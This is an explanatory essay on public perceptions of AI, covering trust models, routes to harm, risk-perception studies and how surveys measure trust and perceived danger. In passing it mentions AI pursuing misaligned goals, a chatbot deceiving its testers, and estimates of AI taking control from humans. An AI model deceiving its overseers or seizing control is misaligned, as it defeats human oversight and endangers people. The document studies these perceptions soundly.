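# When people judge an AI both trustworthy and dangerous

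## What it means to judge an AI trustworthy and dangerous

People make at least two judgements about artificial intelligence (AI): whether a system deserves trust, and whether it could do serious harm. Many people think that an AI system works well, or even means well, and also that it could do great damage. This combination may be unexpected, since one might think that people who trust AI would see little danger in it and people who fear it would keep away.

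Stephanie Stewart, a junior-high science teacher in Utah, comes close to judging AI both trustworthy and dangerous. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that she regularly uses AI to create assignments and help with tests, and that she is deeply concerned about its effects on children. The article also describes a poll of 2,140 US adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of US adults had used a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, in the past week. If both figures are right, at least 29% of adults use these models and think AI is developing too fast. However, *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (TechSpot, 2026) gives a Pew Research Center figure of 49% for chatbot use, which would lower the minimum overlap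 to 13%.

Figures like these show that people use something and worry about it. They don't show whether Stewart thinks her assistant is on her side or only finds it useful.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of the psychological research on trust in AI borrows its vocabulary from a model of trust between people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Trust in this sense is an attitude. It rests on a judgement of the other party's trustworthiness, which has three parts:

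- Competence (Mayer and colleagues write "ability") is skill within some particular domain. An employee may be excellent at technical analysis and hopeless with customers, so a high rating on one task does not carry over to the next.
- Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person trusting, apart from any profit in it. Their example is a mentor who helps a protégé without having to and without reward.
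- Integrity is adherence to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable. Consistency alone does not qualify, since someone may be consistently selfish.

Benevolence needs a broader definition for AI than in the 1995 model, which covers one person's trust in one other. Mayer and colleagues describe a manager who looks after a favourite employee at other people's expense, and that manager is benevolent towards the favourite. A chatbot that helped its user defraud a neighbour would be benevolent in the same narrow sense. For AI, perceived benevolence is better understood as the belief that a system is disposed to act in the interests of the people it affects, including those who never use it. Perceived competence is the belief that it can do its task well, and perceived integrity is the belief that it keeps to accepted norms such as honesty and fairness. A person's trustworthiness judgement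 is their overall view based on these three beliefs.

Reliance is a behaviour, such as taking an AI's advice or handing it a task. In the 1995 model, a person relies on another party only if their trust in that party is greater than the risk they see in the situation. So someone who trusts an assistant a lot may still refuse to let it file a tax return, and someone who trusts it little may let it suggest a recipe. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, review evidence of mismatches between trust and reliance in both directions. Some people report trusting an AI system but don't use it. In one cross-cultural study, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but they revised their opinions about equally after advice from either. Usage figures are therefore a poor measure of trust.

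Low trust also differs from distrust, which is a confident expectation of harmful or dishonest conduct. A person who has no idea what an assistant is disposed to do lacks trust in it without distrusting it.

Some philosophers argue that people can't trust an AI, only rely on it as they rely on a chair, because genuine trust responds to another's good will or commitments and software has neither. Everett and colleagues answer that people treat AI systems as social agents anyway. They cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The philosophers may be right that belief in an AI's good will is always mistaken, but people do hold that belief, and researchers can study how it relates to their fears without deciding whether it is true.

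### Five routes to serious harm

Perceived hazard is the belief that an AI could cause serious harm, by any route. It is broader than "perceived risk" in the 1995 model, which covers only the stakes and uncertainties of the situation and excludes anything that depends on the trusted party. Someone who thinks an AI might turn on its users perceives a hazard, but in the 1995 model most of that worry would count as low trust.

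Some definitions of trust already include danger. Everett and colleagues describe "moral trust" as an evaluation that takes in a system's potential to do harm. If a researcher counts that potential as part of trustworthiness, anyone who rates an AI high on both trust and danger partly contradicts themselves. Separating the AI's intentions from the harm it could do leaves open whether people can judge it both trustworthy and dangerous.

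AI can lead to harm in at least five ways. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* gives a rough idea of how often each comes to mind. Anthropic had a version of its chatbot, Claude, interview 80,508 Claude users and then sorted their worries into categories. Users could voice more than one worry, and they averaged 2.3. The categories only roughly match the five ways below.

- Error. The system tries to help and gets it wrong. Unreliability was the commonest worry, at 26.7%. Good intentions are no protection here. Mayer and colleagues make the same point about people: a well-meaning mentor who does not know whom to tell what can do significant harm to a protégé's career.
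- Misuse by others. The system works as intended and someone uses it for fraud, hacking or weapons (13.0%). A benevolent system might refuse such a request when it recognises one, but a user can disguise the purpose or break the job into innocent-looking pieces.
- Bad aims. The system itself pursues goals that conflict with people's interests. The nearest category is existential risk, which includes uncontrollable or misaligned AI (6.7%).
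- Scale. Each use is harmless and the total is not. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate around the clock. Every one of those trucks could drive perfectly and he would still lose his job. Worry about jobs and the economy stood at 22.3%.
- Dependence. People lose skills, or other people, because the system is so useful. Cognitive atrophy worried 16.3% of the interviewees. Among the language-model users whom Rainie and Anderson surveyed, 39% said they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers.

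Someone who judges an AI benevolent has ruled out bad aims, but not the other four routes to serious harm. Benevolence may reduce those risks, since a well-disposed system would presumably decline some misuse and encourage its users to practise their own skills, but it cannot eliminate them. So an AI can mean well and still be capable of serious harm. The two judgments conflict only for someone who thinks the danger comes entirely from bad aims.

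That person may be unusual. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents are concerned that AI might threaten human survival. Yet Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, read the results as showing much more worry about people using AI to harm others. Malicious use also came up about twice as often as existential risk in the Anthropic interviews, although the interviewees were all active users who had found the product worth keeping.

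Competence reduces some hazards and increases others. A more capable system makes fewer mistakes, but it is also more useful to criminals, cheaper to deploy widely and harder to do without. This is part of what writers on technology mean by "dual use".

People can make the same two judgments about each other. A patient about to have heart surgery may think the surgeon is kind, honest and highly skilled, and also think that the operation could be fatal. The operation is dangerous because of what the surgeon has to do and how little room there is for error. The patient can consistently sign the consent form and be glad that an anaesthetist is watching the monitors. The comparison works well for error but badly for misuse and scale, because a surgeon treats one patient at a time and nobody can copy her or use her skill as their own.

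### Four combinations

Benevolence and hazard both vary by degree, but dividing each into high and low gives four combinations. The examples describe how one person might see a system, and someone else could put the same system in a different cell.

| | Low perceived hazard | High perceived hazard |
|---|---|---|
| High perceived benevolence | A patient tutor that explains school trigonometry | A medical assistant that seems devoted to patients' interests, and whose mistakes could kill |
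| Low perceived benevolence | A shopping recommender that favours the seller, where the worst result is a wasted purchase | An autonomous weapon, as the people within its range see it |

The medical assistant is an example of the mixed judgement. In the bottom row, low benevolence includes indifference as well as ill will, and the recommender is an example of indifference. The table leaves out competence, which can be high in any cell. Everett and colleagues note that autonomous weapons could be more efficient than human soldiers, but that people strongly distrust them, largely because they see the weapons as less moral.

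### Which AI?

A person may seem to hold a mixed judgement about AI when they are judging two different things. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, said in a CBS interview that he tends to believe what GPT-4 tells him even though he should probably be suspicious, according to Business Today's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton says he trusts OpenAI’s GPT-4 chatbot* (2025). TechSpot reported that he also puts the chance that AI eventually takes control from humans at 10 to 20 percent. Anyone who scored him on "trust in AI" and "fear of AI" would find both. But he trusts a chatbot he uses for everyday tasks and fears systems that do not exist yet. CBS News quotes him comparing humanity to the owner of a cute tiger cub, a comparison that depends on the cub and the grown tiger being the same animal. Believing that today's assistant has harmless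 aims gives a person little reason to believe the same of its successors.

At least four things get mixed up in this way: a particular assistant, AI in general, future AI, and the companies that build it. Stewart may also be judging two different things, since the AI that drafts her assignments need not be the AI she thinks harms children. People can judge the companies much more harshly than the products. Only 15% of Americans told Anthropic that they trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. According to Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), Americans dislike the companies and their leaders, yet many regularly use AI, including for questions about health and budgeting.

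*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes what the polling firm Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West", in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. The daily users and the fearful within such a country could be different people, so this pattern could appear even if nobody there judged AI both trustworthy and dangerous.

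Mayer and colleagues wrote in 1995 that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?". For AI, Everett and colleagues extend the question to "Trust which AI to do what?". They cite a worldwide survey of 48,340 people. Almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but people trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI in human resources.

Some mixed judgements pass this check. One of Anthropic's interviewees, in South Korea, had confided in Claude when a friendship became strained because they felt it understood their thoughts well, but now thought this was a stupid choice that had lost them the friend. The praise and the harm both concern the same use of the same assistant. Across the interviews, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times more likely to fear becoming dependent on it. Mixed judgements like these are closer to what psychologists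 call ambivalence, which requires strong positive and strong negative evaluations of the same thing.

### Three senses of "independent"

Whether judgements of an AI's trustworthiness and danger vary independently depends on whether "independently" means that they are separable or that they are unrelated. Mayer and colleagues made this distinction for the parts of trustworthiness. They wrote that competence, benevolence and integrity may each vary independently of the others, but added that being separable does not make them unrelated. Height and weight, for example, are separable because a tall person can be light, but they are still related because tall people tend to weigh more.

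Logical compatibility requires only that one person can hold both judgements about one system without contradiction. The five routes show that this is possible, provided that the person sees some source of danger other than bad aims.

Across a population, the two judgments are statistically independent if knowing how benevolent someone thinks an AI is doesn't help predict how dangerous they think it is. Judgments can be compatible without being independent. Suppose someone puts the chance of serious harm through bad aims at 10%, and through the other four routes together at 20%, and treats the two as unconnected. Their total is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. If they become convinced that the system is benevolent, the total falls to 20%. They still see a serious hazard, but a smaller one, so among people who reason this way the two ratings would correlate negatively. The correlation could also be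 positive, for instance if heavy users see more of both the help and the harm. In Anthropic's interviews, mentions of a benefit and of the matching harm had an average correlation of +0.25. But people can mention a benefit without believing the AI is benevolent, and the interviewer had asked everyone about their hopes and then about their worries.

Whether the two judgements change separately may depend on the evidence a person receives. Learning that fraudsters have been using a chatbot to write convincing letters gives someone reason to think it more dangerous but no reason to think it less well-meaning, while learning that the chatbot deceived its testers gives them reason to revise both beliefs. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether a change in one judgement would change the other. Even a correlation near zero could hide a strong connection, because if good intentions reassure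 some people while others find a likeable machine more sinister, the two reactions can cancel out in the average. To find out, researchers have to give people information that bears on one judgement and see whether the other changes.

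## What risk and trust research predicts

Long before chatbots existed, researchers studied how people combine trust with fear of nuclear power, food additives, employers and government regulators. Their work leads to three competing predictions about AI: perceived benevolence and perceived hazard oppose each other, they are separate, or they can rise together. None of these studies measured whether people thought a machine meant well, so applying them to AI means extrapolating.

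### Prediction one: the judgements oppose each other

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies for their risks, their benefits and nine other qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily. In this approach, which became known as the psychometric paradigm, researchers collect ratings of many hazards on many scales and look for a few underlying dimensions that account for most of the differences. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, contrast it with mathematical models that define risk by outcomes and their probabilities. In a larger study, 175 people rated 90 hazards, from hair dyes and bicycles to nuclear power plants, on 18 characteristics.

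Two dimensions came up repeatedly in these studies. Dread covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Unfamiliarity covers hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. AI might well score high on both, but neither dimension concerns intentions, because hazards such as nuclear reactors don't have any. The closest measure to perceived benevolence is perceived benefit.

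Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) point out in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that risk and benefit probably rise together in the world, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. But people judge riskier things to be less beneficial. They see smoking and alcohol as risky and not very beneficial, and vaccines and antibiotics as beneficial and not very risky. Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found that this inverse relationship was linked to how much a person liked the activity overall. People who liked an activity tended to rate its risks low and its benefits high.

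Finucane and colleagues proposed that people rate both the risk and the benefit of something from their overall good or bad feeling about it, a shortcut they named the affect heuristic. But people might also reason their way to a "net" judgement of risk minus benefit and give that answer to both questions. To separate these explanations, the researchers put some participants in their first experiment under time pressure, which leaves less room for reasoning and should increase reliance on feeling. Fifty-four psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 hazards for risk and for benefit. About half could take as long as they wanted, and the others had 5.2 seconds per item before the computer started beeping.

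The experiment produced three kinds of correlation between risk and benefit:

| What the correlation compares | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 23 hazards, using average ratings | −0.75 | −0.80 |
| 21 hazards as rated by one person (mean over people) | −0.33 | −0.45 |
| Different people's ratings of one hazard (mean over hazards) | −0.12 | −0.37 |

All three correlations became more negative under time pressure, as the affect heuristic predicts, although the change in the middle row was only borderline significant. The first row is the most striking, but it shows that hazards with a good reputation differ from hazards with a bad one, which has little bearing on AI. The bottom row is the relevant one, because whether people who think an AI benevolent also think it less dangerous is a question about how people differ over one technology. The average correlation in that row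 was weak when people had time to think, and the correlations for four of the 23 hazards weren't negative, including air travel at +0.21. Only 26 people were in that condition, so the figures for single hazards are very imprecise.

The second experiment tested whether changing people's judgement of a technology's risk also changed their judgement of its benefit, and vice versa. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student's texts covered only risk or only benefit, and described it as either high or low. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, though the text hadn't mentioned benefits.

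Individual responses were less consistent. The texts shifted the targeted rating in the intended direction in only half of the 657 attempts. In those cases, the other rating moved in the opposite direction, as predicted, 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved in the same direction 23% of the time. So the two ratings moved in opposite directions more often than they moved together, but in fewer than half of these cases.

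Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with a much larger sample, 1,552 people in the US and the UK, and found mostly the same effects. Reading that a technology was risky lowered its benefit rating by about 1.0 point, and reading that it was safe raised it by about 0.7. Reading that it was very beneficial lowered its risk rating by about 0.6, but reading that it had few benefits did not make it seem riskier. Neither study measured whether a change in feeling produced the change in ratings, so the cause remains uncertain. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may simply read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good".

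If one overall feeling drives both ratings, it should also affect judgements of benevolence. Finucane and colleagues compare their result to the halo effect, in which a favourable impression of something makes all its qualities look better. Extending their result to benevolence is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it.

Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich reported in 2000 that people who trusted the authorities responsible for a hazard tended to see less risk and more benefit in it, mainly when they knew little about the hazard. Someone who can't assess a pesticide can still judge the people who regulate it. Siegrist later worked with Timothy Earle and Heinz Gutscher on a model of risk communication. In that model, according to Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2023) in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, the effect of advice about risk depends on both trust in the adviser's motives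 and trust in the adviser's competence. Trust in motives is close to perceived benevolence.

There are two problems with applying this research to AI. First, trust may be a result of people's attitudes to a technology rather than a cause of them. For example, people who dislike genetically modified food for other reasons may lose trust in whoever approves it. Second, a person who trusts a nuclear regulator and fears a reactor is judging two things, whereas an AI can be both the party that someone trusts and the source of the danger. This might link the two judgements more closely than in the case of nuclear power.

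If the first prediction is right, people who see an AI as more benevolent should tend to see the same AI as less hazardous, producing a clear negative correlation. This wouldn't prove that feelings are responsible, because people can also reason carefully that an AI with bad aims is more hazardous. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by telling people that criminals are misusing a chatbot. A careful reasoner would not change their view of the chatbot's benevolence, but someone who relies on an overall feeling would probably think it less benevolent.

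### Prediction two: the judgements are separate

Management researchers have argued for decades about whether trust and distrust are opposites. Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki (2017) sort the positions into three models. In the simplest, trust and distrust are the two ends of one scale, so having little trust in someone is the same as distrusting them. The second adds a neutral region in the middle of that scale, where a person neither trusts nor distrusts. The third has separate scales for trust and distrust, each running from low to high. The second model is enough to explain how someone can lack trust without feeling distrust, but only the third allows a person to have a lot of both.

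The two-scale model comes from Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), in *Trust and distrust*. They treat trust as an expectation of things hoped for and distrust as an expectation of things feared. Crossing the two gives four kinds of relationship:

- Low trust and low distrust: two people barely know each other and have no firm reason to expect good or bad treatment.
- High trust and low distrust: a run of good experiences has left little reason for suspicion.
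- Low trust and high distrust: one person expects to be treated badly, keeps a close watch on the other and avoids depending on them.
- High trust and high distrust: experience has been good in some parts of the relationship and bad in others, so a person relies on the other in some matters and guards against them elsewhere.

Lewicki and colleagues thought that high trust combined with high distrust might be the most common pattern in complex working relationships. If so, mixed judgements about AI would not be unusual.

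Mayer, Davis and Schoorman disagreed, arguing in a 2007 reply that trust always concerns a particular domain. *Trust and distrust*, by Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill, gives the example of a colleague whom one trusts to produce excellent research but not to present to senior executives. The trust and the distrust concern different tasks. On this view, feeling both towards someone in general is unlikely and wouldn't last. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman also complained that other researchers defined distrust as just the opposite of trust, which suggests that a separate scale for distrust adds nothing.

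Saunders and colleagues then tested whether trust and distrust can coexist by studying 56 employees of two English-style local councils that had restructured. One council had avoided compulsory redundancies and kept its staff informed, while the other had made compulsory redundancies and communicated poorly. Employees sorted cards naming feelings, including "trusting" and "distrustful", by how strongly they felt each one about the changes, then explained their choices in an interview. To avoid prompting them, the researchers said only that the study was about their feelings towards the changes.

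The card sort gave little support to the idea that people trust and distrust their employer at once. The interviews gave some support to a weaker claim, that trust and distrust involve different expectations and are expressed in different ways. A study of 56 people in two councils can't settle the question, but the result counts against the view that people normally have high trust and high distrust together.

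The perceived hazard of an AI is broader than distrust, since it includes harm from error, misuse and dependence. Perceived benevolence and perceived hazard could therefore be separate even if Mayer and colleagues are right that trust and distrust are not separate.

If prediction two is right, ratings of an AI's benevolence and hazard will have a correlation near zero, and many people will rate an AI high on both. This is stricter than the two-scale model requires. Guo and colleagues note that hopes and fears may be negatively correlated and still have separate causes and consequences, and Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust*, claim only that the two dimensions *can* vary independently. A moderate negative correlation would therefore count against complete independence but would not show that people have only one attitude. To show that, researchers would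 need to find that whatever changes one judgement always changes the other.

### Prediction three: the judgements can rise together

Some research on public attitudes to regulators suggests that trust and criticism can support each other. EHS Today's *Britain's Occupational Safety Agency Trusted as Risk Regulator* (2003) describes a study of the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Britain. People trusted the agency because they saw it as independent of vested interests and working for the public, even though they had little idea of its core functions. People in focus groups also complained that regulation was petty and that the agency was underfunded and too reactive. The researchers called this combination critical trust, meaning that people rely on an institution while still questioning it.

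Poortinga and Pidgeon (2003), in *Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation*, looked for the same pattern in survey data. The University of East Anglia and the polling firm MORI had interviewed 1,547 people across Britain in their homes (UEA-MORI, 2002). Each person answered detailed questions about one of five issues: climate change, mobile phone radiation, radioactive waste, GM food or genetic testing. The questions included thirteen statements about the government's handling of the issue.

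The answers fell into two clusters, which Poortinga and Pidgeon called general trust and scepticism. General trust covered whether the government was competent, fair, open and willing to listen. Scepticism covered whether it distorted the facts, changed policy without good reason and was too influenced by industry. Taylor-Gooby's *Social Divisions of Trust* reports that general trust accounted for 43% of the variation in answers and scepticism for 16%. Poortinga and Pidgeon treated the two as independent and used them to build a typology running from full trust to deep distrust. People who are high on both have critical trust. Poortinga and Pidgeon argue that a society may often work better with critical but involved citizens than with trusting ones.

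The survey does not show that critical trust was common, because the typical respondent was sceptical but not trusting. Average general trust was below the midpoint of the scale on all five issues, while scepticism was relatively high. Ipsos' *Trust In The Government Low* also shows low trust, with only a quarter to a third of people on each issue thinking the government was acting in the public interest.

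Taken at face value, two independent clusters fit prediction two. Prediction three, that trust and scepticism rise together, also requires assuming that something raises both. Engagement is the obvious candidate, since heavy users may see more of both the help and the harm. They may also feel able to rely on an AI because they keep checking it. In 2026, researchers who surveyed Chinese adults about AI called a similar attitude "vigilant trust".

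However, Taylor-Gooby's analysis of a 2003 follow-up survey on GM food found positive correlations between trust and scepticism in social groups that were probably less engaged. The correlation was +0.45 among people whose highest qualifications were the exams that English pupils take at about 16, and +0.13 in the lowest social classes. It was −0.26 both among people with a degree and in the highest social classes. Middle-class people were much more willing to take part in public consultations, which suggests they were more engaged.

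Taylor-Gooby suggests that people who feel able to challenge the government won't trust it until it has answered their doubts. People who feel they have no say may have the same doubts but trust the government anyway, because they see no alternative. One discussion group described this as "blind faith". Similarly, a worker whose employer makes her use a chatbot may decide she has to trust it but remain afraid of it. Trust and fear would then be positively correlated, but not because of critical trust.

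The signs of these correlations may also depend on how the clusters were extracted. The usual method makes clusters uncorrelated across the whole sample, so a positive correlation in one group tends to be offset by a negative one elsewhere. If that method was used here, the published figures imply that people who thought the government was doing a good job on GM food were less likely to think it distorted the facts, with a correlation of about −0.43. The equivalent figure for the five issues in 2002 is about +0.06. The difference between the groups is more reliable than the sign within either group, because the +0.45 may mean only that trust and scepticism conflicted less among less educated people than among everyone else.

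If prediction three holds for AI, engaged people who see it as more benevolent should also tend to see it as more hazardous. Researchers would have to measure engagement separately, for example by how often people use AI, how much they know about it and whether they check its answers. They would also have to ask whether people feel free not to use it, to distinguish critical trust from resignation.

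### What technology acceptance research left out

Fred Davis's Technology Acceptance Model, published in 1989, is the most widely used model of why people adopt computer systems. It originally did not include judgements of trustworthiness or danger. It explains use by perceived usefulness, the belief that a system would improve one's performance at work, and perceived ease of use. In two studies with 152 users, Davis found that usefulness had a correlation of 0.63 with current use and 0.85 with predicted future use. The correlations for ease of use were 0.45 and 0.59.

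Davis studied office software such as email and text editors. Users had no need to ask whether a text editor was acting in their interests, and most feared nothing worse than losing a document. Perceived usefulness overlaps with perceived competence, but the model doesn't include benevolence, integrity or hazard. Someone who finds a chatbot useful but thinks it might help cause a catastrophe gets the same score as someone who finds it useful and harmless.

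Online shopping made these omissions harder to ignore, because customers had to send money to sellers they had never met. In 2003 David Gefen, Elena Karahanna and Detmar Straub added trust in the seller to the model, and Paul Pavlou added both trust and perceived risk. In Pavlou's version, trust makes people more willing to buy, partly by reducing the risk they perceive. Trust lowers perceived risk in many later models of technology adoption too.

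That makes sense for shopping, where much of the risk is that the seller will cheat or fail to deliver, and trusting the seller means believing they won't. It makes less sense for AI, where a well-meaning system can still do harm through misuse, scale or dependence. A model with an arrow from trust to risk effectively starts from prediction one. The data can still contradict that prediction if the estimated effect is zero or positive. But a single estimate for the whole sample would hide a group of engaged users in whom trust and perceived hazard rise together.

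### How to tell the predictions apart

Some people would hold both views under all three predictions, so finding such people is not enough to tell the predictions apart. Suppose researchers call a rating "high" when it is above the median, and the ratings follow a two-dimensional bell curve. The share of people who are high on both is then 1/4 + arcsin(*r*)/(2π), where *r* is the correlation between the two ratings and arcsin(*r*) is in radians.

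| Correlation | Share high on both |
|---|---|
| −0.75 | 12% |
| −0.37 | 19% |
| −0.12 | 23% |
| 0 | 25% |
| +0.25 | 29% |
| +0.45 | 32% |

If the correlation were as strong as the one Finucane and colleagues found across hazards, about one person in eight would still be in the mixed group. If it were −0.12, their average for a single hazard without time pressure, the group would be almost as large as if the two judgments were independent. A survey needs roughly 540 people to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of −0.12 from zero.

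A fixed cut-off can mislead even more. If 70% of people call an AI well-meaning and 70% call it dangerous, at least 40% must say both, whatever the correlation. If the two judgments were independent, 49% would say both. The size of the mixed group therefore means little until researchers compare it with this expected share.

An overall correlation of zero would not be decisive either, since a positive correlation among engaged people could cancel out a negative one among everyone else. Researchers can check for this by calculating the correlation separately at different levels of engagement, preferably with groups they defined before seeing the data.

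## How to measure trust and perceived danger separately

The three predictions imply different correlations between ratings of an AI's benevolence and its hazard, so testing them requires the same people to rate the same system on both. Public polls rarely collect both ratings because pollsters mostly want to know whether people are for or against AI. Psychologists' questionnaires often count danger as a lack of trust. Anyone designing or judging a questionnaire should look at what the questions are about, what period they cover, how they are worded, what answers they allow, and how researchers score the answers and check the result.

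### The same object over the same period

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Respondents first read a description of AI with examples ranging from music recommendations to military programs. Someone could have been thinking of music recommendations when rating AI's benefits and military programs when rating its risks. To find mixed judgements about the same thing, researchers need to ask about one system doing one job, such as "the assistant you use most, when it answers questions about health".

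The people who might be harmed or helped also have to stay the same. Eom and colleagues asked how risky and how beneficial AI would be for three parties. These are the shares who chose one of the top two answers out of five:

| For whom? | Risky | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 48.6% | 25.5% |
| The average American | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| You personally | 24.1% | 25.3% |

Risk is ahead of benefit by 23 points for society, but the two are about level for the respondents themselves. So a researcher who asked whether an assistant is good for its user, and then whether AI is dangerous for society, would find many mixed judgements partly because the two questions are about different things.

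The same problem arises when the two questions cover different periods. In March 2026, 21% of the Americans in a Quinnipiac University Poll survey thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, a judgment about the present. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, but that question was about what future AI systems "could potentially" do. Someone who trusts today's chatbots and fears their successors, as Geoffrey Hinton does, would count as mixed on this pair of questions. A researcher can avoid this by asking both questions about the same period, or by asking each one twice, about today's systems and about those expected in ten years.

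The words "could potentially" are also a problem, because a person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand may still be very concerned about so great a harm. In the same poll, only 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. It helps to ask separately how likely a harm is and how bad it would be.

### Wording the two questions

Pollsters rarely ask whether people think an AI means well. Eom and colleagues came close when they asked people whether they agreed that generative AI systems "are designed to operate with the public's best interest". About 29% agreed and 42% disagreed. But the word "designed" can make people think about the designers, and a Quinnipiac University poll found that only 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. A person could disagree because they dislike the companies, whatever they think of the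 chatbot. A closer measure of perceived benevolence would be agreement with the statement "This assistant tries to do what is good for the people it affects, including people who don't use it".

Survey questions that ask only about "trust" leave respondents to decide what it means. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 35% of Americans trusted AI at least a fair amount and 58% trusted it little or not at all. Some respondents were presumably judging its accuracy and others its motives. Gallup avoided this in its September 2026 survey by asking only whether people trust AI to provide accurate information, which is a question about competence. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that trust might also involve whether AI is safe, fair and likely to serve people's interests. Researchers comparing trust with perceived hazard should leave "safe" out of the trust questions,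 since safety belongs in the hazard score.

The main choice in measuring perceived danger is whether to ask about harm in general or about each way AI could cause it. Quinnipiac's September poll asked people which of two dangers concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. This ranks the two concerns but doesn't show how many people fear both or how much. Asking separately about error, misuse, bad aims, scale and dependence takes five questions and gives a much better test. Perceived benevolence should correlate negatively with fear of bad aims almost by definition, but we don't know whether it also correlates with fear of error or misuse.

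### Why one scale from "concerned" to "excited" fails

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 US adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Fifty-two percent were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% were equally both. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) collects this poll and four others.

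Answers to this question show which feeling is stronger, but not how strong either one is. The 37% in the middle could include people who are very excited and very concerned, people who are slightly excited and slightly concerned, and people who hardly think about AI. People with mixed feelings can also fall outside the middle, since someone who is very excited but slightly more concerned belongs in the 52%, along with people who see nothing good in AI.

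When Quinnipiac asked about excitement and concern separately in March, 35% of respondents said they were very or somewhat excited and 80% said they were very or somewhat concerned. Pew's 9% is consistent with Quinnipiac's 35% because the polls asked different questions, and many people can be excited without being more excited than concerned.

Other pollsters also use a single scale, and the size of the middle group varies a lot. Gallup (2026) asked whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts. In March, YouGov (2026) asked whether AI's effects on society would be positive, negative or both equally. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) reports responses to an agree-or-disagree question about whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers a similar question with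 a "don't know" option.

| Poll | Negative | Middle | Positive | Don't know or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | |
| Gallup, May 2026 | 39% | 52% | 9% | |
| YouGov, March 2026 | 47% | 27% | 16% | |
| Verasight, May 2026 | 37% | 27% | 35% | |
| YouGov, August 2025 | 36% | 20% | 25% | 19% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 55% | not offered | 34% | 11% |

Blank cells mean that the summaries give no figure. Roser concluded that more Americans are negative than positive however pollsters ask, and these figures mostly support that. A single scale is good enough to show the balance of opinion, but not to count mixed judgements, because offering a middle answer can move half the sample into the middle. The 2025 YouGov poll at least let people say they had no view, and almost as many did so as said the benefits and drawbacks were equal.

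The alternative is to measure each judgement on its own scale, from none to a great deal. Eom and colleagues used scales like these for risk and benefit. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also treats the two separately. In that September poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, an answer that doesn't rule out expecting big benefits.

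### Scoring a mixed judgement

Once researchers have two ratings from each person, they need a way to score the combination. Psychologists often use a formula that Megan Thompson, Mark Zanna and Dale Griffin published in 1995:

ambivalence = (*P* + *N*)/2 − |*P* − *N*|

Here *P* is the strength of someone's positive evaluation and *N* is the strength of their negative one. The first part is the average strength of the two, and the second part subtracts the gap between them. The score is therefore high only when both evaluations are strong and similar. With ratings from 1 to 7, four people might score as follows:

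| Positive | Negative | Positive minus negative | Ambivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The people in the top three rows would all give the middle answer to Pew's question. The formula separates them.

The formula has some odd results, though. When the positive rating is higher, it simplifies to (3*N* − *P*)/2, so the score goes down as the positive rating goes up. Someone who rates an AI 7 for benevolence and 5 for hazard gets a 4, the same as someone who chose the midpoint twice. Most people would say that only the first holds a mixed judgement. Researchers can use the formula as a summary, but they should also report the two ratings.

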